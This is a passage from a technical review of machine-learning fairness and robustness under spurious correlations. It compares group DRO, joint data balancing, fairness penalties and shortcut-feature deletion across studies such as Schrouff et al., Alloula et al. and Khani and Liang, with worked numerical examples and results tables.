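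Tree ensembles have since lost their lead on small tables to TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on millions of synthetic datasets. It makes predictions for a new table from the examples it is shown, without further training. Its developers generated each synthetic dataset from a causal model, which could make TabPFN less prone to shortcuts. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested this in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* by adding an artificial feature that averaged 1 for people with a positive label and 0 for everyone else. In the test data, its average for people with a positive label was −1, reversing the correlation. The table gives results on the reversed data, with fairness gaps averaged over two attributes per dataset.

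| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | TabPFN | 87% | 25 points | 10 points |
| Heart disease | Random forest | 68% | 29 points | 30 points |
| Heart disease | Logistic regression | 49% | 7 points | 11 points |
| Bank customers | TabPFN | 97% | 8 points | 22 points |
| Bank customers | Random forest | 94% | 7 points | 44 points |
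| Bank customers | Logistic regression | 90% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Law students | TabPFN | 21% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Law students | Random forest | 56% | 16 points | 18 points |
| Law students | Logistic regression | 19% | 4 points | 12 points |

On the heart data, logistic regression relied on the planted shortcut, while TabPFN largely ignored it. Yet logistic regression had a much smaller demographic-parity gap and about the same equalized-odds gap. This is probably because the planted feature depended only on the label, so it caused errors about equally often in every group. TabPFN's larger demographic-parity gap may reflect different base rates across groups. The heart dataset has only 303 patients, so these gap estimates are imprecise.

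The law data is a more extreme case. TabPFN misclassified 79% of the students, so its worst-group accuracy was at most 21%. But both of its fairness gaps were smaller than those of the random forest, a tree ensemble that was right more than twice as often.

Liu, Khalil and Goel also trained the models on samples from which they had removed 70% of certain people, such as minority students with high test scores. On the law data, TabPFN remained accurate, at 89% compared with 88% for the random forest, but it had a larger equalized-odds gap, at 33 points compared with 23. On the heart data, TabPFN had the smaller gap, at 8 points compared with 12. Resistance to a planted shortcut therefore did not reliably protect people who were underrepresented in the training data.

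### Attempts to treat robustness and fairness as one problem

Robustness methods can improve fairness when the unfairness comes from a correlation that no longer holds when the model is used. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments on biased data and tested them on unbiased data. They used invariant risk minimization, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in several training environments. This method gave higher accuracy and better fairness on the test data than ordinary training.

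Mehta makes a much more general claim, that spurious correlations, imbalanced data and unfairness are interchangeable in their effect on worst-group accuracy. He measures all of them by the information that a model's predictions contain about the attribute once the true label is known:

B = I(Ŷ; A | Y)

B is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. Let α be the difference between the share of people with the attribute among positive examples and the share among negative examples. According to Mehta, when both labels are equally common, a spurious correlation of strength α lowers worst-group accuracy as much as a group imbalance of (1 + α)/(1 − α) to 1. For α = 0.9, that is 19 to 1.

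The proof does not support this. It starts from an upper limit on the worst group's error, which Mehta attributes to Fano's inequality, but that inequality gives a lower limit. A simple case also violates the upper limit. Suppose 5% of women and 5% of men have a disease and a model classifies everyone as healthy. B is zero, and the formula limits the worst group's error to 29%, but the model misses every sick person.

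The experiments are also hard to reconcile. Mehta reports that worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on the Adult income data differed by 3.7 points, close to a predicted 4.1, but his own results for ordinary training are 47.2% and 71.2%, a difference of 24 points. His version of group DRO reached 73.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for Sagawa and colleagues. Carrying methods over from one field to the other may still be useful, but this formula does not reliably predict when it will work.

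### The choice of groups

When a model serves women worse than men, training it on groups defined by sex can fail or do harm, as Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*. They adapted four image and text datasets to the same design. In the chest X-ray version, the label is fluid around the lungs, the shortcut is a pacemaker, and the protected attribute is the patient's sex. Half of each sex has the condition, but in the training data the shortcut matches the label for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, the label, shortcut and sex are independent.

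They trained 306 models with group DRO, resampling and two other methods, and varied only the groups that each method used. The table gives the lower of the accuracies for the two values of the protected attribute, and the difference between those accuracies, averaged over group DRO and resampling. The last column gives the smallest distance from the test distribution that reweighting those groups can achieve.

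| Groups used in training | Lowest accuracy | Accuracy gap | Distance from test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points | 0.527 |
| Protected attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points | 0.527 |
| Protected attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points | 0.527 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points | 0.527 |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points | 0.113 |
| Shortcut, label and protected attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 points | 0 |

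Training on groups defined by the protected attribute did not narrow the fairness gap for that attribute any more than training on random groups did. Training on groups defined by the shortcut and the label halved the gap, although those groups did not involve the protected attribute. The increases in the gap in the second to fourth rows are small compared with the variation between runs. Training on groups defined by the protected attribute alone more clearly harmed overall performance, lowering AUROC on the test data in 10 of 16 experiments.

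The last column helps to explain this. Shortcut, label and protected attribute together divide the data into eight combinations. In the test data each has a share of 1/8. Let p_i be the share of combination i in the reweighted training data. The published distances correspond to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D = (1/8) · Σ log [(1/8) / p_i]

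Before reweighting, two of the eight combinations of sex, shortcut and label each have a share of 23.75%, two have 20%, two have 5% and two have 1.25%, so D is 0.527. Balancing the sexes changes nothing because they are already equal in number. Balancing the four combinations of shortcut and label makes the rare cases, such as healthy patients with a pacemaker, as common as the others. D falls to 0.113 rather than zero because 80% of the rare cases still come from one sex. Balancing all eight combinations removes that imbalance too.

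Across groupings, Alloula and colleagues found that this distance correlated with test performance, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.97 in magnitude. They could calculate the distance only because they had built the bias themselves. A hospital would seldom know which shortcut was responsible, and may have no record of who has a pacemaker. Their design also rests on the assumption that a shortcut causes the whole gap. If a disease looked different in women, or doctors recorded it less carefully in them, balancing pacemakers would not help.

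Training for the worst group can help even when the groups are imperfect. When Alloula and colleagues mislabelled half of the shortcut-and-label groups, the lowest accuracy was still 74.1%, better than with ordinary training. Splitting groups further at random made little difference. In an earlier, harder test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which gave Group DRO 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. A developer who suspects several shortcuts can therefore include them all with a moderate loss of worst-group accuracy, provided that each combination has enough examples.

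### Penalizing the worst errors of both kinds

Group DRO treats a group's loss as a single number, while equalized odds separates missed diagnoses from false alarms. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. In each batch of images, the method finds the group whose sick patients get the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients get the highest. It searches all age, race and sex groups together, so the first could be older patients and the second women. It adds one penalty if the first group's sick patients don't score clearly above the batch's healthy patients, and another if the second group's healthy patients don't score clearly below the batch's sick patients.

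For missed diagnoses, the penalty is zero or the following margin, whichever is larger:

log Σ e^s (over all healthy patients) + log Σ e^(−s) (over sick patients in the worst group)

Here s is a patient's score before it is converted to a probability. The first term is close to the highest score of any healthy patient, and the second is close to minus the lowest score of any sick patient in the group. Suppose the healthy patients score −1 and 1, and the group's sick patients score 0.5 and 2. The margin is 1.13 − 0.30 = 0.83, because one sick patient scores below a healthy one. If that sick patient scored 3 instead of 0.5, the margin would be −0.56 and the penalty would disappear.

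The method is meant to reduce equalized-odds gaps, but its penalty has no term for the gap itself. As long as the worst groups stay the same, lowering the scores of sick patients in other groups cannot reduce the penalty. It therefore gives little incentive for levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making predictions worse for the better-off groups.

Kurian and colleagues tested it on 3,300 retinal scans labelled for glaucoma. To measure disparity, they divided the lowest true-positive rate of any group by the highest, did the same for false-positive rates, and subtracted the average of the two ratios from 1.

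| Training method | Disparity by age | Disparity by race | Disparity by sex | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.402 | 0.398 | 0.261 | None |
| Group DRO | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.271 | −0.011 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.314 | 0.335 | 0.171 | −0.061 |
| Worst-group equalized-odds penalty | 0.269 | 0.249 | 0.161 | −0.006 |

Group DRO reduced the disparities by age and race but not by sex. Just Train Twice reduced all three but lost the most AUROC. The new penalty had the smallest disparities of the four and lost the least AUROC. On chest X-rays, it also had a lower average disparity than group DRO.

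Ratios can make small differences look large. If two groups have equal true-positive rates and false-positive rates of 1% and 2%, the disparity is 0.25, although the equalized-odds gap is only one percentage point. Kurian and colleagues also did not report worst-group accuracy, and a small change in AUROC does not show that the worst-served group gets more correct diagnoses at the cut-off a hospital would use.

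## Balancing the training data between groups

Group DRO changes what training minimizes. Joint balancing keeps ordinary training but resamples or reweights the data so that label and attribute become statistically independent. Each example gets the same weight as in Makar and colleagues' robustness penalty:

w(y, a) = P(Y = y) · P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a)

The weight is below 1 for combinations of label and attribute that occur more often than they would if the two were independent, and above 1 for those that occur less often.

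Suppose a hospital has records of 400 patients, half of them women, and a quarter of all patients are sick. The table shows each group's weight, in patients, before and after balancing.

| | Original | Labels balanced | Jointly balanced | Weight in joint balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick women | 80 | 160 | 50 | 0.625 |
| Sick men | 20 | 40 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Healthy women | 120 | 80 | 150 | 1.25 |
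| Healthy men | 180 | 120 | 150 | 0.83 |
| Share of women who are sick | 40% | 67% | 25% | |
| Share of men who are sick | 10% | 25% | 25% | |

Balancing the labels alone, so that sick and healthy patients count equally, doesn't remove the shortcut. A woman's odds of being sick are six times a man's both before and after balancing, and the difference in base rates grows from 30 percentage points to 42. Balancing the sexes alone would change nothing, because the hospital already has as many women as men. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing the labels can make the split between attribute values less even, as it does in this hospital's data, where women go from 50% of the total to 60%.

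A developer can apply the weights to the loss, repeat examples from rare groups or discard examples from common ones. To get four groups of equal size by discarding, the hospital would have to keep only 20 patients in each and lose 80% of its records. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying the training examples that cause a model's failures on minority groups and removing only those, usually a small number.

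Because joint balancing equalizes base rates, any model that satisfies equalized odds on the balanced data also satisfies demographic parity there, but this may not hold for the original population. Suppose a model detects 80% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, whatever their sex. In the balanced data, it flags 27.5% of both women and men. Among the hospital's actual patients, it flags 38% of women and 17% of men. A developer who measured demographic parity only on a balanced test set would miss this 21-point gap.

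### Four tasks with planted shortcuts

Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing on tasks where they had added the shortcut themselves, so they knew the causal graph. They evaluated each model on test data in which the label and the attribute were unrelated.

The first task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Coloured noise covered the top of each image. The noise was red in 95% of the training images with one label and blue in 90% of those with the other. The task is anti-causal because the digit determines what the image looks like.

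The second task, a causal one, was to predict from the text of an Amazon clothing review whether readers had found it helpful. The planted attribute determined which of two nonsense endings was added to common words such as "the" and "my".

The other two tasks also used the digits. In one, a green cross appeared at the top left or top right of the image, and its position was also linked to the label. Schrouff and colleagues balanced label and noise colour but not the cross. In the other, the noise colour depended on both the label and the attribute, which entangled the two. Similarly, the colour of a bear's fur in nature depends on both the kind of bear and where it lives.

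| Task | Training data | Accuracy on training distribution | Accuracy on test data | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, coloured noise | Original | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 53.9 points |
| Digits, coloured noise | Jointly balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 1.8 points |
| Reviews | Labels balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% | 54.2 points |
| Reviews | Jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 6.0 points |
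| Digits, with a cross | Jointly balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 9.4 points |
| Digits, entangled colour | Jointly balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 55.4 points |

The gap here is the average of the differences for positive and negative examples, so the larger difference can be up to twice the gap.

On the plain digits, balancing the training data restored both robustness and fairness. A classifier trained to recover the noise colour from the resulting network's representation did no better than guessing.

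Both measures also improved on the reviews, but the worst-group accuracy of 39.9% is still worse than random guessing. Schrouff and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy from 65.8% to 57.4% on the training distribution as a large sacrifice, but part of that drop comes from losing the shortcut. On the test data, where the word endings were useless, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate than the other model.

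On the digits with a cross, the network had a fairly small gap between colours but weak worst-group accuracy. It had learned to use the cross, which no longer predicted the label in the test data. Its mistakes were probably about equally common on images with red and blue noise, so they barely affected the gap. Someone who checked only equalized odds for the balanced attribute would have thought the model was nearly fixed.

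With entangled colour, one group had an accuracy of zero because of how the noise was generated. In training, the noise had its second colour if either the label or the attribute was 1. Images with the first colour therefore always had label 0, and the network could rely on that. In the test data, the colour depended only on the attribute, so images with label 1 and attribute 0 also had the first colour, and the network got all of them wrong. Accuracy on the other three groups averaged about 90%. Balancing had made the label and attribute independent, but the network could still predict the label from the colour, which depended partly on the attribute.

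### When balancing is enough

Schrouff and colleagues give a condition under which joint balancing is certain to work, given unlimited data and ideal training. Split the features into X⊥, the part that the attribute does not influence, and R, everything else. The original data must meet two requirements:

- X⊥ is independent of A among examples with the same label.
- R is independent of both Y and X⊥ among examples with the same attribute value.

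In the balanced data, the probability of a label y given all the features is then proportional to

Σ_a P(X⊥ | y) · P(R | a) · P(y) · P(a) = P(X⊥ | y) · P(y) · P(R)

P(R) is the same for every label, so it cancels, and the best model does not use R. Without balancing, P(y, a) would replace P(y) · P(a). The sum over a would then depend on the label, so R would help predict the label. The first requirement makes the resulting model risk-invariant, and no other risk-invariant model has a lower loss.

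The plain digits meet both requirements. The reviews fail the first because text quality and the attribute are related among helpful reviews. The cross and the entangled colour fail the second because both still carry information about the label when the attribute is known. Failing either requirement is a warning that balancing may not work, but it sometimes works anyway.

Even with suitable data, balancing can fail if the network's internal representation mixes the shortcut with useful features so thoroughly that its last layers cannot separate them. Balancing does not prevent this mixing. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the mixing explains why Kirichenko and colleagues' method of refitting the last layer on balanced data worked only with networks pre-trained on large datasets.

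If a second shortcut is the problem and the dataset has labels for it, the obvious remedy is to balance the training data on it too. Alloula and colleagues got their best results by balancing every combination of label, shortcut and protected attribute. But each added variable multiplies the number of groups and leaves fewer examples in each.

### Balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

For the plain digits, balanced data match data from a world in which the unwanted link never existed. In a causal graph, this means deleting one arrow and leaving the others as they were. Schrouff and colleagues proved that balancing does not have this effect in general, and a causal task shows why.

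In the earlier example of product reviews, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed, and readers find both detailed and positive reviews more helpful. Suppose 70 of 100 positive reviews and 30 of 100 negative ones are helpful. Joint balancing then gives a weight of 0.71 to helpful positive reviews and unhelpful negative ones, and 1.67 to the rest.

| | Detailed, before | Detailed, after | Brief, before | Brief, after |
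|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 50 | 40.5 | 50 | 59.5 |
| Negative reviews | 50 | 59.5 | 50 | 40.5 |

Balancing makes helpfulness unrelated to sentiment, as intended, but it also makes detail more common in negative reviews, although detail was unrelated to sentiment before. This happens because balancing gives more weight to negative reviews that readers found helpful, and most of those are detailed. Deleting the arrow between sentiment and helpfulness from the causal graph would have left detail and sentiment independent.

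Balancing does not remove the shortcut either. Among detailed reviews in the balanced data, 79% of the positive ones and 70% of the negative ones are helpful. This gap is much smaller than the original one of 90% to 50%, but a model trained to minimize average loss would still use sentiment.

### Why adding a penalty can do harm

In a causal task with a confounder, Veitch and colleagues recommend a demographic-parity penalty, because a model that ignores the attribute satisfies demographic parity. That is true on the original reviews, but on the balanced ones, a model that predicts "helpful" for every detailed review does so for 40.5% of positive reviews and 59.5% of negative ones. This gap increases the penalty, and the model can shrink the gap only by using sentiment or by relying less on detail, which is the feature it should use.

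In Schrouff and colleagues' Amazon experiment, models trained on the original data with a medium or strong penalty were about equally accurate however strongly the attribute and the label were linked in the test data. On balanced data, a medium penalty made accuracy depend more on that link. Models trained on balanced data were also less accurate overall than models trained on the original data with a similar penalty. For tasks of this kind, Schrouff and colleagues advise using the penalty without balancing first.

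They tried an equalized-odds penalty on the balanced digits, with different results for each version:

- It made little difference to the plain digits, where balancing had already worked.
- It greatly improved worst-group accuracy on the entangled digits, until it became so strong that it overwhelmed the training. Among images with label 0, the noise colour reveals the attribute, so the penalty discourages the network from using it.
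- On the digits with a cross, worst-group accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Schrouff and colleagues think the network came to rely on the cross alone.

The same penalty greatly improved one model and made another much worse, although both tasks were anti-causal and both datasets were balanced in the same way. The difference was an unbalanced second shortcut, which a developer working with real photographs may not know about.

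### Balancing and a fairness penalty on CelebA

Schrouff and colleagues then studied the CelebA hair task, whose full causal graph is unknown. They trained an image-recognition network on the original photographs, on a jointly balanced set of 4,096, and on the original photographs with an equalized-odds penalty. They tested all the networks on balanced data. The last column shows how well a simple classifier could recover gender from the network's representation, where 50% is guessing.

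| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Recovery of gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.1% | 31.4% | 24.3 points | 86.8% |
| Joint balancing | 83.9% | 67.4% | 12.5 points | 70.9% |
| Joint balancing, pre-trained network | 87.4% | 72.6% | 11.1 points | 74.0% |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.1 points | 63.0% |

Joint balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy and halved the gap. The penalty nearly eliminated the gap, but it also reduced worst-group accuracy to less than half of what ordinary training achieved. Of the four networks, the penalized one ranks first by a wide margin on equalized odds and last on worst-group accuracy.

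The network probably achieved equality by calling nearly everyone "not blond". Because the gap was almost zero, it must have been about as inaccurate for women as for men on the label it got wrong. Its average accuracy could still reach 81.3% only if no more than about 22% of the test photographs had that label, so the label was probably "blond". Such equality is levelling down, since blond women lost the accuracy they had under ordinary training and blond men gained none.

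Worst-group accuracy varied between training runs by about 17 points either way with the penalty and 9 with ordinary training. The evidence that the penalty did worse than ordinary training is therefore weaker than the evidence that it did worse than balancing.

After balancing, the worst group was still 16 points below the average. Schrouff and colleagues used the other two results to look for the cause. If a poor representation were responsible, pre-training should have closed the gap, but it narrowed it by only about a point. If the features were entangled, the penalty should have helped the worst group, as it did with the digits. Instead it failed, as it did on the digits with a cross, which suggests a second confounder. They checked the 39 other attributes recorded in CelebA and found no obvious candidate. Several weak correlations may add up, or the confounder may be something that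 nobody labelled. The diagnosis is plausible but indirect, because a penalty that is too strong can also ruin a network.

### Gender bias in image labelling

In an earlier study of balanced data, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) already suspected that unlabelled features were the main cause of bias. They examined bias amplification, in which a model's predictions are more strongly tied to gender than its training labels are. In imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with activities, women appear cooking twice as often as men, and models trained on it had predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

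To measure amplification, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the gender of the person in a photograph from the model's outputs alone. They compared its accuracy with that of a second classifier, which guessed gender from the true labels after random errors had made those labels as inaccurate as the model. The difference is the amplification:

amplification = accuracy from the model's outputs − accuracy from equally inaccurate labels

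They did this for imSitu and for COCO, a collection labelled with everyday objects, before and after removing photographs until each label appeared about equally often with women and with men. F1 is a standard score that penalizes both missed and false labels.

| Dataset | Training data | Gender guessed from outputs | Gender guessed from labels | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Original | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points | 53.8 |
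| COCO | Balanced | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points | 42.9 |
| imSitu | Original | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 points | 40.1 |
| imSitu | Balanced | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 points | 33.9 |

Balancing made the labels nearly useless for guessing gender but did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues explain this with the example of cooking photographs that show equal numbers of men and women but often include children. A model may learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. Since children appear more often with women across the whole collection, the model will then predict cooking more often for women. Researchers can't balance the data for children if children aren't labelled.

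The result for COCO is less bleak than the amplification figures suggest, because the model's outputs did reveal less about gender after balancing, though the drop was only about as much as the drop for the labels. The size of the amplification is also hard to interpret, because the first classifier received the model's detailed scores and the second received only yes-or-no labels. The first therefore had more information to use, even if the model was unbiased. This does not affect the comparison between original and balanced data.

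Balancing also left only about 6,200 of COCO's 22,800 training photographs, and performance fell by 11 points. Training the network on all the photographs to hide gender from a second network reduced amplification on COCO to 4.6 points and lowered F1 by only about one point. These measures do not include the models' accuracy for the worst-served group, so the effect on robustness is unknown.

Later work supports the explanation. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) found cues to gender throughout computer-vision datasets and concluded that attempts to remove gendered information may be less effective than hoped.

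### Balancing a billion captioned images

Image-text models such as CLIP learn from captioned images on the web to match a picture to any phrase. They have no fixed list of labels, which makes it harder to decide what to balance. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 of these models, each on a billion image-text pairs, to test what balancing could achieve.

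Their algorithm extends joint balancing to many labels at once. Let s be 1 if an example shows a woman and 0 otherwise, let π be the share of women the developer wants, and let y be 1 if the example involves a certain occupation. The algorithm looks for weights q that bring two averages close to zero:

E[q · (s − π)] and E[q · (s − π) · y]

The first average is zero when women make up a share π of the whole weighted dataset, and the second is zero when they make up the same share of the examples with that occupation. Meeting both conditions for all the occupations meant discarding about 10% of the data.

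Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried to deal with features like the children in Wang's study. A model might connect pilots with men even after balancing, because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. So in some runs they also balanced gender against related things that a language model had suggested, such as computers and briefcases.

Balancing reduced two kinds of bias, but balancing the related things as well helped with only one of them. It further reduced the general preference for "man" over "woman" as a description of images that give no evidence of either. For the association of particular occupations with one gender, it gave a worse result than balancing occupations alone, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many constraints at once.

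The timing of the balanced data also affected the two differently. The general preference followed whatever data the model was trained on last, even if that was only the final 10% of training, so a short period of fine-tuning on balanced data could correct it. The occupational associations changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether it came first or last, so developers who want to weaken them have to balance the data from the start.

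Balancing made the models better on average at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. Most of the discarded examples showed people, who are rare in the classification benchmarks and common in the caption-matching ones. A later experiment used a newer type of model, trained on ten billion examples after removing images with poorly matching captions. In that experiment, balancing slightly improved every quality score.

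In that experiment, the model saw one picture of a man and one of a woman and had to choose which showed, for example, a nurse. For the most biased occupation, balancing reduced the gap between how often the model chose each gender from 38.8 percentage points to 29.9 on one set of face photographs, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of more varied scenes. With a gap of 29.9 points, the model still chose one gender about 65% of the time. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough to make a model behave fairly in use, and they recommend combining it with changes to training or to the model's outputs.

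## Deleting the shortcut feature

Deleting the shortcut from the model's inputs is a more direct remedy than balancing the data, which leaves the shortcut in place. For instance, words such as "gay" can be masked in comments before a toxicity filter processes them. Accuracy often falls as a result, and researchers usually explain this by saying that the remaining features may be too noisy to predict the label well or that the deletion may have damaged them. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves that accuracy can fall even when neither explanation applies, and that the same deletion can improve predictions for one group and worsen them for another.

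### The shortcut as a guess about unseen features

Their smallest example has two useful features, z₁ and z₂, which determine the target exactly:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂

The shortcut is s = z₁ + a·z₂, for some number a. It adds no information, because anyone who knows z₁ and z₂ can calculate it. The training data is a single example with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1, and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in simple linear models.

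Without the shortcut, the model learns a weight of 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂. With the shortcut, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which reduces the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + a·z₂

The model with the shortcut behaves as if z₂ had a weight of a, and deleting the shortcut changes that weight to 0. The true weight is 2, so deletion raises the error whenever a is between 0 and 4, because a is then closer than 0 to the true weight.

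With a third feature, deleting the shortcut can affect groups differently. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and again train on one example where only z₁ is nonzero.

| | Weight of z₁ | Weight of z₂ | Weight of z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model with the shortcut | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Model without the shortcut | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut gives the right weight for z₂ and a badly wrong one for z₃. If z₂ varies mostly among women and z₃ mostly among men, deletion makes predictions worse for women and better for men, although sex is not an input to either model. (Khani and Liang's text swaps the two groups, but their numbers imply this result.)

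The general condition uses the same idea. Let θ be the true weights of the target and β those of the shortcut. Let Π be the projection onto the directions that the training examples cover, and write θ⊥ and β⊥ for the parts of θ and β outside those directions. Training gives the shortcut the weight

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

Deletion raises a group's average squared error exactly when

w² · E[(β⊥·z)²] < 2w · E[(β⊥·z)(θ⊥·z)]

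where the averages are over that group. In directions that the training data does not cover, the model without the shortcut uses weights of zero, and the model with it uses wβ⊥. Deletion does harm if wβ⊥ gives better predictions for the group than zero does. With more varied training data, θ⊥ and β⊥ shrink, and so does the difference between the two models.

### Why separate causes or balanced data do not guarantee a benefit

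Deleting a shortcut can increase error even when the shortcut and the label depend on entirely different features. Suppose y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₂ + z₄, and the only training example has z₁ = z₂ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. The model with the shortcut gives z₁, z₂ and s a weight of 1/3 each. For a new example with z₃ = z₄ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, the correct answer is 1. This model predicts 1/3 and the model without the shortcut predicts 0, so deletion increases the error. If z₄ is −1 instead, the model with the shortcut predicts −1/3, and deletion reduces the error.

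It is also not enough for the shortcut and the label to be independent. In the next example, y = z₁ + z₃ and s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄. The shortcut equals 1 in every row, so it carries no information about the label in training or testing. Test set A is from Khani and Liang, and test set B shows that the result can be reversed.

| Data | z₁, z₂, z₃, z₄ | Correct answer | Without the shortcut | With the shortcut |
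|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test set A | 0, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Test set A | 0, 2, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Test set B | 0, 0, 1, −2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Test set B | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the shortcut lowers the total squared error from 1.89 to 1 on test set A but raises it from 0.44 to 1 on test set B. Khani and Liang proved that no condition on the shortcut and the label alone can guarantee that deletion helps, because the effect also depends on how the other features vary. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that, on real data, choosing training subsets with a weaker link between shortcut and label did not reliably make models more robust.

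### Lipstick, earrings and toxic comments

Khani and Liang then tested deletion on nonlinear models. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The shortcut was a separate yes-or-no input for whether the person was wearing earrings. The last column gives the results of a repair that uses unlabelled photographs.

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after the repair |
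|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Deleting the shortcut feature raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points. If earrings were a protected attribute, the equalized-odds gap would have fallen from 52 points to 23. Robustness and fairness therefore both improved, but average accuracy fell by one point, and about two-thirds of the people were in groups that lost accuracy. The remaining gap may be partly due to the photographs, which still show the earrings.

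Khani and Liang removed the shortcut from a toxic comment filter by replacing 17 identity terms with a neutral token. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. Across the 17 terms, the largest difference in accuracy shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4 on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 on harmless ones, so the filter became much fairer by equalized odds. But while accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, accuracy on toxic comments containing the word fell by 40. Gay people could discuss their lives with less risk of being wrongly flagged, but the filter missed far more of the abuse that mentioned them.

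Some of the 40-point loss may reflect bad labels. Annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic, for example, so a filter that ignored the word would be scored as wrong for allowing the comment. Other comments really are abusive with one identity term and harmless with another, and masking the term removes information needed to classify them.

### Repair by self-training

The repair first uses the model with the shortcut to label a large set of unlabelled examples. A new model without access to the shortcut then learns from these labels and the original ones. In the two-feature example, the unlabelled data shows how s depends on z₂, so the new model can learn the weight a for z₂. Khani and Liang proved that in their linear setting the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the model with the shortcut. It therefore recovers the lost accuracy but also repeats the errors that the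 shortcut caused.

In practice the copy was imperfect, which helped some groups. On the lipstick task, self-training recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept nearly all of the gain for people who wore only earrings. It worked less well on pairs of handwritten digits, where the label was the left digit and the right digit matched it 90% of the time. Deleting the right digit's label from the inputs raised accuracy on mismatched pairs from 53.4% to 64.1%, but self-training lowered it to 56.7%. Average accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.1% after the deletion and returned to 92.7% after self-training. On toxic comments, self-training recovered only about half of the small loss in average accuracy.

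### When deleting one shortcut strengthens another

If two shortcuts both help to fit the training data, the model can put weight on both. Suppose all three useful features again have a true weight of 2, and the shortcuts are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. Trained on one example in which only z₁ differs from zero, the model gives each shortcut a weight of 2/3. Deleting s₂ raises the weight of s₁ to 1. The model's effective weight on z₂ then changes from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2, while its effective weight on z₃ changes from −2 to 0, which is closer.

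Khani and Liang deleted hair colour from a CelebA lipstick classifier that also used earrings. Accuracy for people who wore only earrings, already the group with the lowest accuracy, fell slightly, from 37.0% to 33.3%.

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects with other ways of removing a shortcut. In their UrbanCars dataset, a model has to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture also has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and in training each of these matches the type of car 95% of the time. The table gives the accuracy, calculated from the published gaps, when one or both are misleading.

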